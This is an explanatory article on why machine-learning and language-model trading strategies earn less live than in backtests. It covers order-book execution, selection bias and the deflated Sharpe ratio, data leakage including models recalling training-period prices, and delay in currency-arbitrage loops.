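# Machine-learning trading models in live markets: latency, drift and the gap between backtest and live results

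## How a trading model is built, tested and put to work

A machine-learning trading model is a statistical model fitted to past market data. Its output determines what to buy or sell, how much and when. Banks, hedge funds, specialist high-speed trading firms and private investors use such models on stocks, currencies, futures and cryptocurrencies. The models range from small decision trees that respond to a price change within microseconds to large language models that process the day's news to set positions held until the next day.

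Before risking money, a developer runs a backtest, a simulation of how the model would have performed on past data. Live performance, the result of sending real orders as data arrive, tends to be worse. In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, Liu (2026) measured the difference for 1,726 rules-based strategies that ten financial institutions had marketed to professional investors. With every strategy rescaled to a volatility of 10% a year, annual returns were 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points lower after launch than in the backtest. Liu regards that as a lower bound, because the returns leave out transaction costs and because the institutions never launched the strategies that failed their own screening. These strategies follow fixed rules and need not involve machine learning, but they go from backtest to market in the same way.

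### From market data to a fill

Many exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A limit order names a side, a price and a quantity, and waits in the book until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it. *Agent-based model of information diffusion in the limit order book trading* (2025) gives a small example. The best bid, the highest price anyone will pay, is 98.1, and the best ask, the lowest price anyone will accept, is 98.4. The mid-price lies halfway between them at 98.25, and the gap, the spread, is 0.3. Traders usually state such amounts in basis points, hundredths of one percent, and here the spread comes to about 31 of them. With some invented quantities added, the book might look like this:

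| Side | Price ($) | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 98.6 | 200 |
| Ask | 98.5 | 100 |
| Ask | 98.4 | 60 |
| Bid | 98.1 | 80 |
| Bid | 98.0 | 120 |

Every new order, cancellation and trade reaches the trading system as a message in the exchange's data feed. The system updates its own copy of the book and computes features, the model's numerical inputs. One simple feature compares the 80 shares at the best bid with the 60 at the best ask; more volume on the bid side makes a rise in the mid-price more likely (*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, 2025). Hong, Zheng and colleagues fed their models the mid-price and the volumes at up to ten price levels (*In-Network Market Prediction Using Machine Learning and Limit Order Books*, 2026). In training, each past snapshot also needs a label, the outcome the model should have predicted. In that study, the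 label was whether the mid-price rose, fell or stayed the same over the next 100 ticks of data.

Suppose the model now forecasts that the mid-price will rise by 20 basis points. A rule must still turn that number into a position, given the current holding, likely costs and risk limits, because "a forecast is not a portfolio" (Zhu and Cai, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*). The machine-learning methods tested in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) use a crude rule. They predict a return for each of ten cryptocurrencies, rank them and buy the top few. The neural network in *AlphaZeroBeta* (Belyakov, 2026) outputs portfolio weights directly, without a separate forecast. A further step then adjusts the weights so that equal dollar amounts are bet on rising and falling prices.

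Say the rule calls for 100 shares. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available, so it buys 60 shares at 98.4 and 40 at 98.5. Each of these executions is a fill, and the average price is 98.44, about 19 basis points above the mid-price at the moment of decision. The order has also emptied the 98.4 level, so the best ask is now 98.5 and the mid-price is 98.30. This rise of 5 basis points, caused solely by the trader's own order, is called market impact. Selling the shares straight back would fetch 98.1 for 80 of them and 98.0 for the other 20, a loss of $36 on $9,844, or 37 basis points before fees. Even if the whole book rose by 20 basis points, as forecast, the round trip would lose money.

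A limit order to buy at 98.1 avoids paying the spread but may not be filled. Most books use price-time priority, so the best price trades first and, at equal prices, the earliest order does. The new order is therefore behind the 80 shares already waiting at 98.1. If someone sends a market order to sell 100 shares, those 80 trade first and the new order gets 20, a partial fill. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the unfilled remainder stays in the book. If the price instead rises as the model predicted, nobody sells at 98.1 and the trader earns nothing from the correct forecast.

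### Testing in time order

Developers divide their historical data into three parts. They use the training data to fit the model's parameters, the validation data to choose among versions and settings, and the test data to measure performance. Market data need to be divided by date. A random division, which works well enough in many fields, could put Wednesday in the training set and Tuesday in the test set, so the model would learn from data later than the day it is supposed to predict. *From Prediction to Action* (2026) tests only on later periods for this reason. Yu and colleagues did the same on a larger scale, training on 2021 to 2023, choosing settings on 2024 and reporting results for 2025.

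A model tested on a single year may do well only because that year's market conditions happened to suit it. Walk-forward testing therefore repeats the training and testing over successive periods. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) trains on 252 trading days, about a year, and tests on the next 63. It then moves both windows forward by 63 days and repeats the process, which gives 34 test periods in a ten-year sample. Together, the test periods form a simulated trading record in which no decision uses later data.

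The training window can expand to keep all past observations or roll forward at a fixed length. A rolling window makes the model less sensitive to breaks in market behaviour, as *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) points out, but it discards older data. Fu (2025), in *The New Quant*, also recommends leaving a gap, called an embargo, between the training and test windows so that information about an event in one does not leak into the other.

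Two measures of success recur in this literature. Yield is profit divided by the money put in: $100,000 that grows to $112,000 in a year has yielded 12%. The Sharpe ratio sets the return against its variability,

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns,

with everything stated per year. If safe government bills paid 4% and the strategy's annual returns had a standard deviation of 16%, the ratio is (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5. For daily data the usual conversion multiplies the daily ratio by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, on the assumption that one day's return is independent of the next.

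A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a real edge, but if its returns are normally distributed, it would still trail the risk-free rate in about 31 years out of 100. One year of live results, good or bad, therefore proves little. CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* points out that the ratio penalises large gains as heavily as large losses and that its negative values carry little information.

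Walk-forward results are best examined period by period. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tests a strategy that trades PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The strategy's Sharpe ratios in three successive test years were 2.14, −0.07 and −0.50. It made $13,794 on twelve trades in the first year. The other two years had one trade each and together lost $3,187, so all of the overall profit came from the first year. Although the tests were out-of-sample, meaning only that the model had not trained on the data, all three years were still simulated.

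### Why a market differs from a stable prediction task

Market data are non-stationary, meaning that their statistical properties change over time, whereas handwritten digits, for example, stay much the same from year to year. Such a change in the data a live model receives is called drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to outcomes does not. For example, spreads may double in a panic while a heavy bid side precedes a rise as often as before. In concept drift, the relation itself changes, for instance when a heavy bid side no longer precedes a rise.

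Even without drift, the signal in returns is weak. In the stock data of *The Limits of Complexity* (2026), the mean return is 0.028% and the standard deviation is 3.49%, a ratio of about 0.8%. It would take about 62,000 independent observations to distinguish an average that small from zero by the usual standard of two standard errors. The ratio is only a rough guide, since a model may predict variation around the average as well as the average itself. But *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. When the inputs carry little true signal about the market's return, the best-tuned large model shrinks to the historical average, a forecast that ignores the inputs.

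*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues instead that the weakness is often a statistical illusion. Finite samples keep even good methods from recovering the true signal, so test results understate how predictable returns are. That may well be right, and it would matter for research into better methods. It matters less to someone trading today's model, which earns nothing from a pattern it could not learn from the available data.

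Competition from other traders may also reduce a model's returns. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, had the chatbot judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares, then simulated buying the good and selling the bad. With GPT-4, the strategy averaged 34 basis points a day before costs. But the Sharpe ratio of the ChatGPT strategy fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang link the decline to the spread of language models among investors, and call the evidence suggestive. Market conditions also changed over those years, so competition may not explain all of the decline, but one would expect returns to fall when many people can buy the same forecast.

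Finally, a trading model's own orders can move the price it is trying to predict, as the 100-share order above did. Zhu and Cai stress that this impact is nonlinear and depends on volatility, liquidity, urgency and the order's share of trading. A model that makes money trading $10,000 can lose money trading $10 million on the same forecasts.

### Accounting for the gap

These difficulties fit into a simple account:

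live result = backtest result − selection and leakage − delay − execution cost and impact − drift

Every item is a return over the same period. Selection is the luck that enters when a developer tries many versions and keeps the best. Leakage is a backtest's use of information that was not available at the time of the simulated decision. Delay covers price changes before the order arrives, and execution cost covers fees, the spread and unfilled orders. Drift is the loss from market changes since training. Zhu and Cai use a related equation, which deducts fees, spread, impact, delay, financing and venue-specific costs from the return on the positions actually held. Their equation covers trading in more detail but does not address whether the backtest was reliable.

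The account helps to locate losses, but its parts interact, so adding them up can give the wrong total. Suppose a backtest shows a profit of 12 basis points per trade, delay alone would remove 5, drift alone would halve the signal and remove 6, and trading costs 4. Subtracting all three gives a loss of 3 basis points. But once drift has halved the profit to 6, delay removes proportionally less, 2.5 instead of 5, and the loss after trading costs is only half a basis point. Interaction can also make losses larger. In a turbulent market, prices move further each second and spreads widen, which increases the losses from both delay and execution.

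Yu and colleagues ran 14 methods for three and a half months in 2026 as paper trading, in which orders go to an exchange's test environment with simulated money. They also backtested the same methods over the same dates, so market change cannot explain any difference between the two. The size of the difference in return had almost no correlation with latency (about 0.05), and ten of the 14 methods did better in paper trading than in the backtest. A modest relation could easily be missed with only 14 methods. Still, the result counts against assuming that each second of delay lowers returns by a fixed amount, and it shows that a factor separating backtest from live results can raise returns. Studies that isolate one such factor also have limits. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) measures leakage by changing one backtest rule at a time and does not model how sources of leakage interact.

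### Microseconds, seconds and days

Which loss dominates depends largely on how fast the system has to act. When it has to act within microseconds, delay and place in the queue matter most, because opportunities are brief and rivals are after the same ones. Hong and colleagues moved their model from a server to a network switch to save time, but the switch had room for a random forest of only four shallow trees, against as many as 300 deeper ones on the server. Accuracy fell only slightly for Diamondback Energy shares, from 70.7% to 69.5%, but for AstraZeneca it fell from 65.7% to 47.2%.

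Systems that act in seconds or minutes do not compete on speed. In the paper trading of Yu and colleagues, the time from decision to execution averaged about 19 seconds for machine-learning methods, 187 for methods based on language models and 523 for agents, which add components such as memory or several cooperating models. Such delays do harm when the price moves before the trade is executed. The exchange also charged 0.10% on each purchase or sale of a coin, so buying a coin and selling it again cost 0.20% before the spread. A model that trades often on forecasts of small price moves can lose its whole edge to these costs.

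For a portfolio that changes once a day, a delay of a few seconds usually matters little, and selection and drift are the main dangers. A developer can try thousands of versions of a model on ten years of data, which contain only about 2,500 trading days. Live results accumulate just as slowly, so a failing model can trade for months before the failure is clear. Market impact also matters more if the fund is large. Delay can still limit a slow system, however. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that GPT-4 matched the direction of the market's first reaction to news on about 90% of days, but that reaction was over before their strategy could trade, so it could capture only the smaller price drift that followed.

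## Why a backtest overstates what a model will earn

Selection and leakage inflate the backtest before a model sends its first order, so later results fall short of it even if the market never changes.

### The best of many trials

Suppose a developer tries N strategies and none has any skill, so that each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Measured over y years, their ratios still scatter around zero with a standard error of about 1/√y, and one of them has to come out on top. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the average height of that winner:

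expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − γ) Z(1 − 1/N) + γ Z(1 − 1/(N·e))]

Here γ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant), e is about 2.718, and Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For N = 100 the two Z values are 2.33 and 2.68, and the bracket comes to 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53 standard errors. With five years of data one standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45. The best of 100 worthless strategies should therefore show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 a year. Other cases follow in the same way:

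| Strategies tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 1.22 |

Developers can easily test many versions of a strategy. Gencay (2026) points out in *What survives honest evaluation?* that a strategy with only seven on-off settings has 128 versions, and that a language model that writes and tests its own strategies runs dozens of backtests before its operator sees any results. Developers seldom disclose N, the number of trials, and without it nobody else can tell whether a ratio of 1.1 is impressive or ordinary. A separate test set does not solve the problem by itself, because the developer may look at the test result, change the model and test again, which makes the test set part of the search.

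The formula assumes independent trials, but the trials in real searches are rarely independent. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on a fixed day of each month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test that ignored the search put the chance of a true ratio below zero at less than 1%. The formula gives about 1.9 for 8,800 independent trials. A single random series is weak evidence, but a shortfall is expected because buying on the 11th and buying on the 12th are nearly the same strategy. In *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (2014), Bailey, Ger and colleagues ran a similar search 400 times. The winners' Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 on the data used to choose them and on zero on fresh random data.

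A strategy chosen for its backtest can go on to lose money, not just earn nothing. This can happen when a strategy's gains tend to reverse, because money crowds into it or because prices overshoot. The search then favours versions that have just had their good run. In simulations with such reversals, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues found that the better a version did in the first half of the data, the worse it did in the second. They chose the strength of the reversal themselves, so the simulations show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

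### Correcting for the search

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) introduced a measure that sets a higher threshold for a strategy's Sharpe ratio as the number of trials grows. In an experiment by Gencay, the language model GPT-4.1 assembled 100 strategies for large US stocks from a fixed menu of components, and the system logged every backtest, 102 in all with the reference strategies. On data from 2017 to 2021, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks in equal amounts.

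The calculation starts with a threshold, SR₀, the ratio that the luckiest of 102 skill-less trials would be expected to reach. It is the bracket from the formula above, 2.54 for 102 trials, times the standard deviation of the trials' own Sharpe ratios. Gencay reports a threshold of 1.21, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.48. The observed spread takes the place of 1/√y because the strategies in a real search differ in merit as well as in luck. The next step measures how far the winner stands above the threshold and turns the distance into a probability:

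deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

T is the number of returns, SR and SR₀ are per period rather than per year, and Φ is the cumulative normal probability. The denominator adjusts for skewed returns and frequent extreme values, which make a measured ratio less reliable, but the adjustment matters little here. The winning strategy's annual Sharpe ratio exceeded the threshold by 0.48, and the standard error over five years is 0.45, so Φ(0.48/0.45) is about 0.86, below the customary 0.95. From 2022 to 2025, a period the search had not used, the strategy's ratio was 0.18 and it returned 4.7% in total, while the equal-weight portfolio returned 40.8%.

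The deflated Sharpe ratio requires an accurate count of trials and assumes they are independent. The test is too strict if 100 near-identical strategies count as 100 trials, and too lenient if earlier failed attempts are left out. A low score also doesn't prove that a strategy will lose money. Gencay repeated the search five times with 18 trials each. All five selected strategies made money in the later period, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but their deflated ratios were between 0.15 and 0.29. Holding the same stocks had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over those years, so caution was reasonable, though more because the evidence for an edge was weak than because there was evidence against one.

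Another measure, the probability of backtest overfitting, tests whether the trial that does best in one part of the data also does well in the rest. The method divides the daily returns of all trials into the same 16 blocks of time. For each of the 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks, it finds the trial with the best Sharpe ratio on those eight and ranks that trial against the others on the remaining eight. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen trial ranks in the bottom half. If the choice reflects only luck, the share should be around one half.

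The calculation needs the returns of every discarded trial. It also treats the blocks as interchangeable, so it is poorly suited to a strategy that worked until 2019 and then stopped, because good years end up on both sides of most splits. Another limitation is that it uses only rank. In the 102-trial search, the probability was 0.01 because the winner kept outranking a field of mostly losing strategies, but the winner's Sharpe ratio still collapsed. The measure did better in Gencay's search over 39 exchange-traded funds, where the probability was 0.80 and the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

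### What happened to large collections of strategies

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) examined 888 strategies that users had written on Quantopian, an online platform for building and backtesting trading algorithms. Each strategy had at least six months of data from after its user finished writing it. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the Sharpe ratio over this later period (R² below 0.025). The gap between backtest and later results was also wider for strategies whose users had run more backtests, as expected if selecting the best of many backtests inflates the result.

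Quantopian simulated the later results by running the finished code on data that arrived afterwards, so they are out-of-sample but contain no real fills, although some retellings call them live. The low R² needs careful interpretation because a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. Even a perfect forecast of each strategy's true ratio would explain only part of the later variation. The link between the number of backtests and the size of the gap is more informative than the R².

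Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, studied 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and marketed. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73% lower after launch than in the backtest. The reduction was more than 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Complex strategies have more settings to adjust and so, presumably, go through more trials. In Liu's larger and more recent sample of bank strategies, the fall in returns corresponds to a drop of 0.21 to 0.31 in the Sharpe ratio. Neither study can separate the effect of selection from that of market changes after launch, including the decline in returns when other investors copy a published signal.

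### Information from the future

Correcting for the number of trials does not protect against leakage. Gencay planted a strategy that could use the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the later one, and its deflated ratio was 1.00, the maximum. A Sharpe ratio of 35 is obviously too high to be real, but ordinary leaks inflate results less and are easier to mistake for skill. Most of them come from routine data handling.

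Revised data are a common reason that backtests overstate returns. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of economic growth and correct it for years, and companies sometimes restate their accounts. If the first estimate was 1% and today's database shows 2%, a backtest that reads today's database trades on a number nobody had at the time. Similarly, profits for the quarter that ended on 31 March may not become public until May, so a backtest that files them under March trades on them weeks early. A point-in-time database stores each value with the time it became available and keeps the old value when a correction arrives. A query for 2 May returns what an investor could have known on that date.

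A backtest can also overstate returns if it uses a list of today's large companies, which leaves out those that went bankrupt or shrank and includes some whose rise nobody could have foreseen. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how 56 of today's large US stocks would have performed. Held in equal amounts, they returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. In 2026, when the list benefited little from hindsight, they returned 11.4% against 12.1%. Part of the 2020 gap may reflect the equal weighting, but a model that picked from this list at random would have appeared skilled that year. The remedy is to choose the stocks for each test date from the index's members on that date, and to keep companies in the data until they leave the exchange.

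Overlapping labels can leak test data into training. Suppose a model predicts returns over the next 20 trading days and its training data end on 31 December. The label of the last training row depends on prices through late January, which belong to the test period. Purging removes every training row whose label uses test-period prices, here the last 20. The embargo mentioned earlier adds a margin for slower leaks. For example, if a developer also trains on data from after the test period, as some forms of cross-validation do, a 60-day average computed shortly after the test still includes test days. Even after purging, overlapping labels provide much less evidence than the number of rows suggests, because ten years of daily data contain about 2,500 rows but only 125 separate 20-day returns.

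Normalising the inputs can also leak future data into a backtest. Developers usually rescale each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If a share rises steadily from $50 to $150 over ten years, its average over the whole decade is $100. Against that average, a price of $60 in the second year looks far below normal, and a model that buys whatever is below normal will profit in the backtest because the average includes the higher prices that came later. The developer should compute the average and standard deviation from the training window alone and apply them unchanged to the test data.

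A timing error of a few hours can make a losing news-trading rule look profitable in a backtest. Wang tested a rule on headlines from 2026. The rule buys a stock for one day after reports of better-than-expected results or a raised forecast, and bets against it after the opposite. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade. When it used publication times and traded from the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7. The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market had closed. The first backtest matched a headline from 16:05 to the 16:00 price, so the rule bought at a price set before the news existed. The false profit came mainly from this stale price. Language-model agents that saw the evening headlines early, but had to trade at the next open, made no better decisions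 than agents that did not see them early.

A developer can test for such leaks directly. Wang replaced all prices and headlines after a chosen cut-off day with random ones and replayed the run. If anything the model received up to that day changes, information from the future has reached it. With cut-offs at fixed points, the check missed three of the four types of planted leak in every 2026 run, because the agents traded every fifth day and no cut-off fell on a trading day. After Wang moved the cut-offs to trading days, the check caught all 48 planted leaks.

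### Language models that have read about the test period

Dating the inputs carefully does not prevent leakage if the model learned about the test period during training. A large language model trained on text up to 2024 has learned from articles about what share prices did in 2020, so it may do well in a backtest on 2020 by recalling what happened.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, tested for this bias directly. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day, allowing "unknown" as an answer. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model put a probability of 99.99% on "up". Kodak had announced a large government loan the day before, and its shares more than quadrupled during the day on the 29th. They then had the model judge headlines, and compared its forecasts for dates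 it recalled well and badly. When the model rated a headline one step more favourably, the next-day return was 0.21 percentage points higher, and one standard deviation more recall added 0.067 points to that difference. The added effect of recall disappeared in 2024, after the model's training data ended.

It is harder to determine how much a language model's backtested profits depend on its having seen the test period in its training data. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. They chose two periods with similar market gains, 13.8% in the second and third quarters of 2021 and 13.4% in the third and fourth quarters of 2024. Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period, and total returns were 50% to 72% lower. In a separate test, they altered the news, prices and indicators the agents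 received, and 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

These effects are large, but the test was limited. It compared one period on each side of the cutoff, matched on market return but not on which stocks rose or how sharply. All five agents use the same model, so their results are not independent. Li, Zeng and colleagues conclude that almost every published agent fails to beat a random baseline after the cutoff, but in another of their tests, also after the cutoff, the agent system TradingAgents earned 59% on Nvidia shares between July 2024 and June 2025, against 28% for holding them. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites the fall of 51% to 62% as evidence that backtests overstate live performance, but both periods were simulated.

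*DatedGPT* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by varying only the models' training text. Yan, Tang and colleagues trained twelve small language models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each on text collected up to that year. They had the models classify about 61,000 stock headlines as good, bad or neutral. When the previous year's model classified each year's headlines, buying on good news and betting against bad news had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. When the 2024 model classified all the headlines, the ratio was 3.65. So leakage accounts for about an eighth of the higher ratio, far less than the half or more in *Profit Mirage*. These models have only 1.3 billion parameters, however, and larger ones can store much more about individual companies and dates.

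In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) suppressed the influence of memorised outcomes while a model was generating its answer. This cut average returns on past data by 67% for the most affected of five mid-sized models. For the three larger models, average Sharpe ratios in 2025, a period outside their training data, stayed within 0.10 of the original. This is what one would expect if the method removes recall without changing the rest of the forecast, but the test covered only five very large companies.

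A model that remembers past stock moves does not always profit from them in a backtest. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in 2022, without supplying any data, and the answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For the period after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25. The model's forecasts were no better with real company names than with the names hidden. Across 43 pairs of runs, agents that saw real names earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mostly because they kept more of their money in stocks. How much recall inflates a backtest seems to depend on the model and the task, so results for years before the cutoff should include a recall test as well as the return.

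*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a testing framework called FINSABER to examine how the choice of stocks and dates affects backtest results. The published test of the agent FinMem covered five stocks over about six months and reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for Tesla. When Li, Kim and colleagues reran the same months, the ratio was 0.93 with one version of GPT-4o and 0.40 with another. They then tested FinMem and a second agent, FinAgent, over 2004 to 2024, drawing stocks from the historical membership of the S&P 500 and including those later delisted. On randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. FINSABER does not remove what the models may recall from training, but any such recall should have helped the agents. Both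 still did worse than buying and holding, so for these two, a flattering choice of stocks and months looks like the larger problem.

### What a clean backtest leaves open

A backtest with dated inputs, an accurate trial count and no recall can still mislead, because history is short. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of data before its ratio is two standard errors above zero, and few machine-learning models stay in use unchanged for that long. Results from language models also vary between runs. When Wang repeated a run and changed only the random seed, the total return shifted by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was 8.7 points.

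Even in a backtest free of the errors described above, a profit may come from a rising market rather than the model's skill, so its source needs a separate test. Wang split the returns of 91 agent runs into the part explained by holding the market and well-known groups of stocks, such as fast-growing companies, and a remainder, called alpha, that might reflect skill. The first part accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and no run had a statistically significant alpha.

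Forward tests such as live contests rule out leakage, since a model cannot be trained on future data. Without real orders, though, they still cannot show whether the model's trades would have been filled. Historical prices record only other people's trades, so every backtest has to assume whether a limit order would have reached the front of the queue and how other traders would have responded to it.

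## What delay does to a currency-arbitrage model

Assumptions about fills matter most when a profit depends on several orders all filling before any of their prices changes. Triangular arbitrage, which converts money from one currency to a second, then a third, then back to the first, is a simple case. It needs no price forecast, so most of the gap between simulated and real profit comes from delay and execution.

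### A loop of exchange rates

Fenn, Howison and colleagues (2008), in *The Mirage of Triangular Arbitrage in the Spot Foreign Exchange Market*, give an example. One euro buys 1.2065 dollars, one dollar buys 115.72 yen, and a euro costs 139.60 yen. A trader who starts with €1 million gets $1,206,500, then ¥139,616,180, and finally €1,000,116. The profit of €116 is about 1.2 basis points. Multiplying the three rates together gives the same answer directly:

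rate product = 1.2065 × 115.72 × (1/139.60) = 1.000116

A product above one means a profit if all three trades, or legs, go through at the quoted prices. The product is usually slightly below one because each conversion costs part of the spread.

Three currencies allow only two loops, one in each direction, but ten currencies allow 240 loops of three trades and many more that are longer. Software therefore treats the market as a graph, in which each currency is a node and each exchange rate is an arrow between two nodes. An arbitrage is a loop whose rates multiply to more than one. Replacing each rate with the negative of its logarithm turns the multiplication into addition, so a profitable loop has a total below zero. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can detect these loops.

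Linear programming goes further and finds the most profitable set of trades. Its unknowns are the amounts to convert along each arrow, and its main constraint is that a trader cannot pay out more of a currency than comes in.

### A yield above the maximum

Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Triangular Arbitrage Detection via Graph Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to propose the amounts instead. A graph neural network describes each node by a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the lists of neighbouring nodes. Zhang's network does this in three layers and weights the neighbours' lists by the exchange rates. The data were 1,000 synthetic markets, each containing the dollar, euro, pound and yen, with random exchange rates within what Zhang calls a realistic range.

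| Method | Average yield | Time per market |
|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 6.3% | 147 ms |
| Linear-programming solver | 6.0% | 320 ms |
| Bellman–Ford | 5.8% | 215 ms |

A yield of 6% is 600 basis points, about 500 times the profit in the euro–dollar–yen example. The random rates could easily produce a yield that large. If a program draws each rate independently from a range of 5% either side of a consistent value, the product of three such rates has a standard deviation of about 5%. Four currencies allow 14 loops of three or four trades, so the best loop will nearly always show a profit of several percent. In a real market, traders would close such gaps long before they grew that large.

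The network's 0.3-percentage-point lead over the solver is a more serious problem. Bellman–Ford can miss the maximum profit because it stops at a profitable loop, which may not be the best one. But a linear-programming solver returns the highest profit the constraints allow, so no method that obeys the same constraints can beat it. Unless Zhang scored the methods differently, the network must have broken the constraints to get its lead.

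Zhang's training method makes this likely. The solver must satisfy the constraints exactly, but training only penalises the network for breaking them, by an amount that grows with the square of any imbalance between inflow and outflow. Suppose the network converts €100 into $120.65 and then sells $121.01. It appears to have earned an extra 0.3%, but the trader has to pay for the missing 36 cents, which cancels the gain. Hong and Klabjan (2025) make the same objection to the penalty in *Graph Learning for Foreign Exchange Rate Prediction and Statistical Arbitrage* and also criticise the use of synthetic data.

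A larger penalty would not fix this. The formula penalises surpluses as well as shortfalls, and an arbitrage profit is a surplus, because the trader ends with more of a currency than they paid out. A penalty strong enough to prevent every imbalance would also prevent every profit. Zhang also defines the loss as profit minus penalty and then minimises it, which, taken literally, would train the network to lose money. The sign is presumably an error in the write-up.

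All three methods also treat prices as fixed during the calculation. According to Fenn and colleagues, the euro–dollar rate alone had more than 100 price updates a minute at busy times. If three pairs each updated at random at that rate, the chance of at least one update would be about 52% in 147 milliseconds and 80% in 320. Many updates would leave the arbitrage opportunity in place, but some would eliminate it. Zhang's experiment does not account for this, so the faster method gains no advantage from its speed in the results.

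A time of 147 milliseconds is not fast for this task either. An ordinary processor can multiply the exchange rates in all 14 loops in less than a microsecond, so much of the solver's 320 milliseconds was probably software overhead. Zhang revised the paper in October 2025, but the higher yield claimed in the abstract is still based on a synthetic dataset.

### How long real opportunities last

Aiba, Hatano and colleagues (2002), in *Triangular arbitrage as an interaction among foreign exchange rates*, looked for profitable loops in real quotes for the dollar, yen and euro from January to March 1999. The product of the three exchange rates was above one for 6.4% of the time, or about 90 minutes a day, although many of these opportunities were too short to use. They then simulated a trader who needs time to recognise an opportunity and execute the trades. The trader made money if the two steps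 together took no more than a few seconds.

Their prices came from information companies and were indicative, so the banks quoting them did not promise to trade at them. Fenn and colleagues point out that an indicative price can differ from an executable one by a few basis points, which is more than most arbitrages are worth. Dealers may also be slow to update such quotes when trading is busy, and one outdated quote can look exactly like an arbitrage.

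Fenn and colleagues instead used executable prices, which the bank HSBC recorded every second. Over four weeks in October 2005, they found 10,018 arbitrage opportunities in loops of the dollar, euro and Swiss franc. Of these, 60% lasted a second or less and 95% lasted five seconds or less. About 94% were worth less than 1 basis point. Only 119 reached 2 basis points, and five reached 10.

The amounts available to trade limited the profit further. In the example above, a trader might find €10 million available on the first leg but only $10 million on the second. The loop then has to shrink to €8.29 million, and the third leg may shrink it again. Opportunities were most frequent in the busiest hours but lasted the least time then, because more traders were competing to take them.

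Data quality explains only part of the contrast with 1999. In *Free Lunch! Arbitrage Opportunities in the Foreign Exchange Markets*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2012) studied firm quotes, which commit the bank to trade, from the electronic platform EBS. The chance that an opportunity would disappear within one second rose from below 50% in 1999 to about 90% by 2009. Their later paper, *Execution Risk and Arbitrage Opportunities in the Foreign Exchange Markets* (2020), estimated that the expected profit of an attempt, after allowing for trading costs and the risk of missing a leg, was positive before 2005 and negative afterwards.

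A trader in 1999 may therefore have been able to act a few seconds late and still profit, even if indicative quotes exaggerated how much. Ito and colleagues link the change to banks' computers, which connected directly to EBS in large numbers from 2005. A strategy backtested on the years up to 2004 could have looked sound and then lost money because other traders had become faster, even if the data and the model contained no errors.

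Their estimate depends on an assumption about fills, because the EBS data do not identify the banks. If a quote stayed the same or improved over the next second, they counted the order as filled. If it worsened, either the trader or somebody else had taken it, so they assigned a probability of success and varied it.

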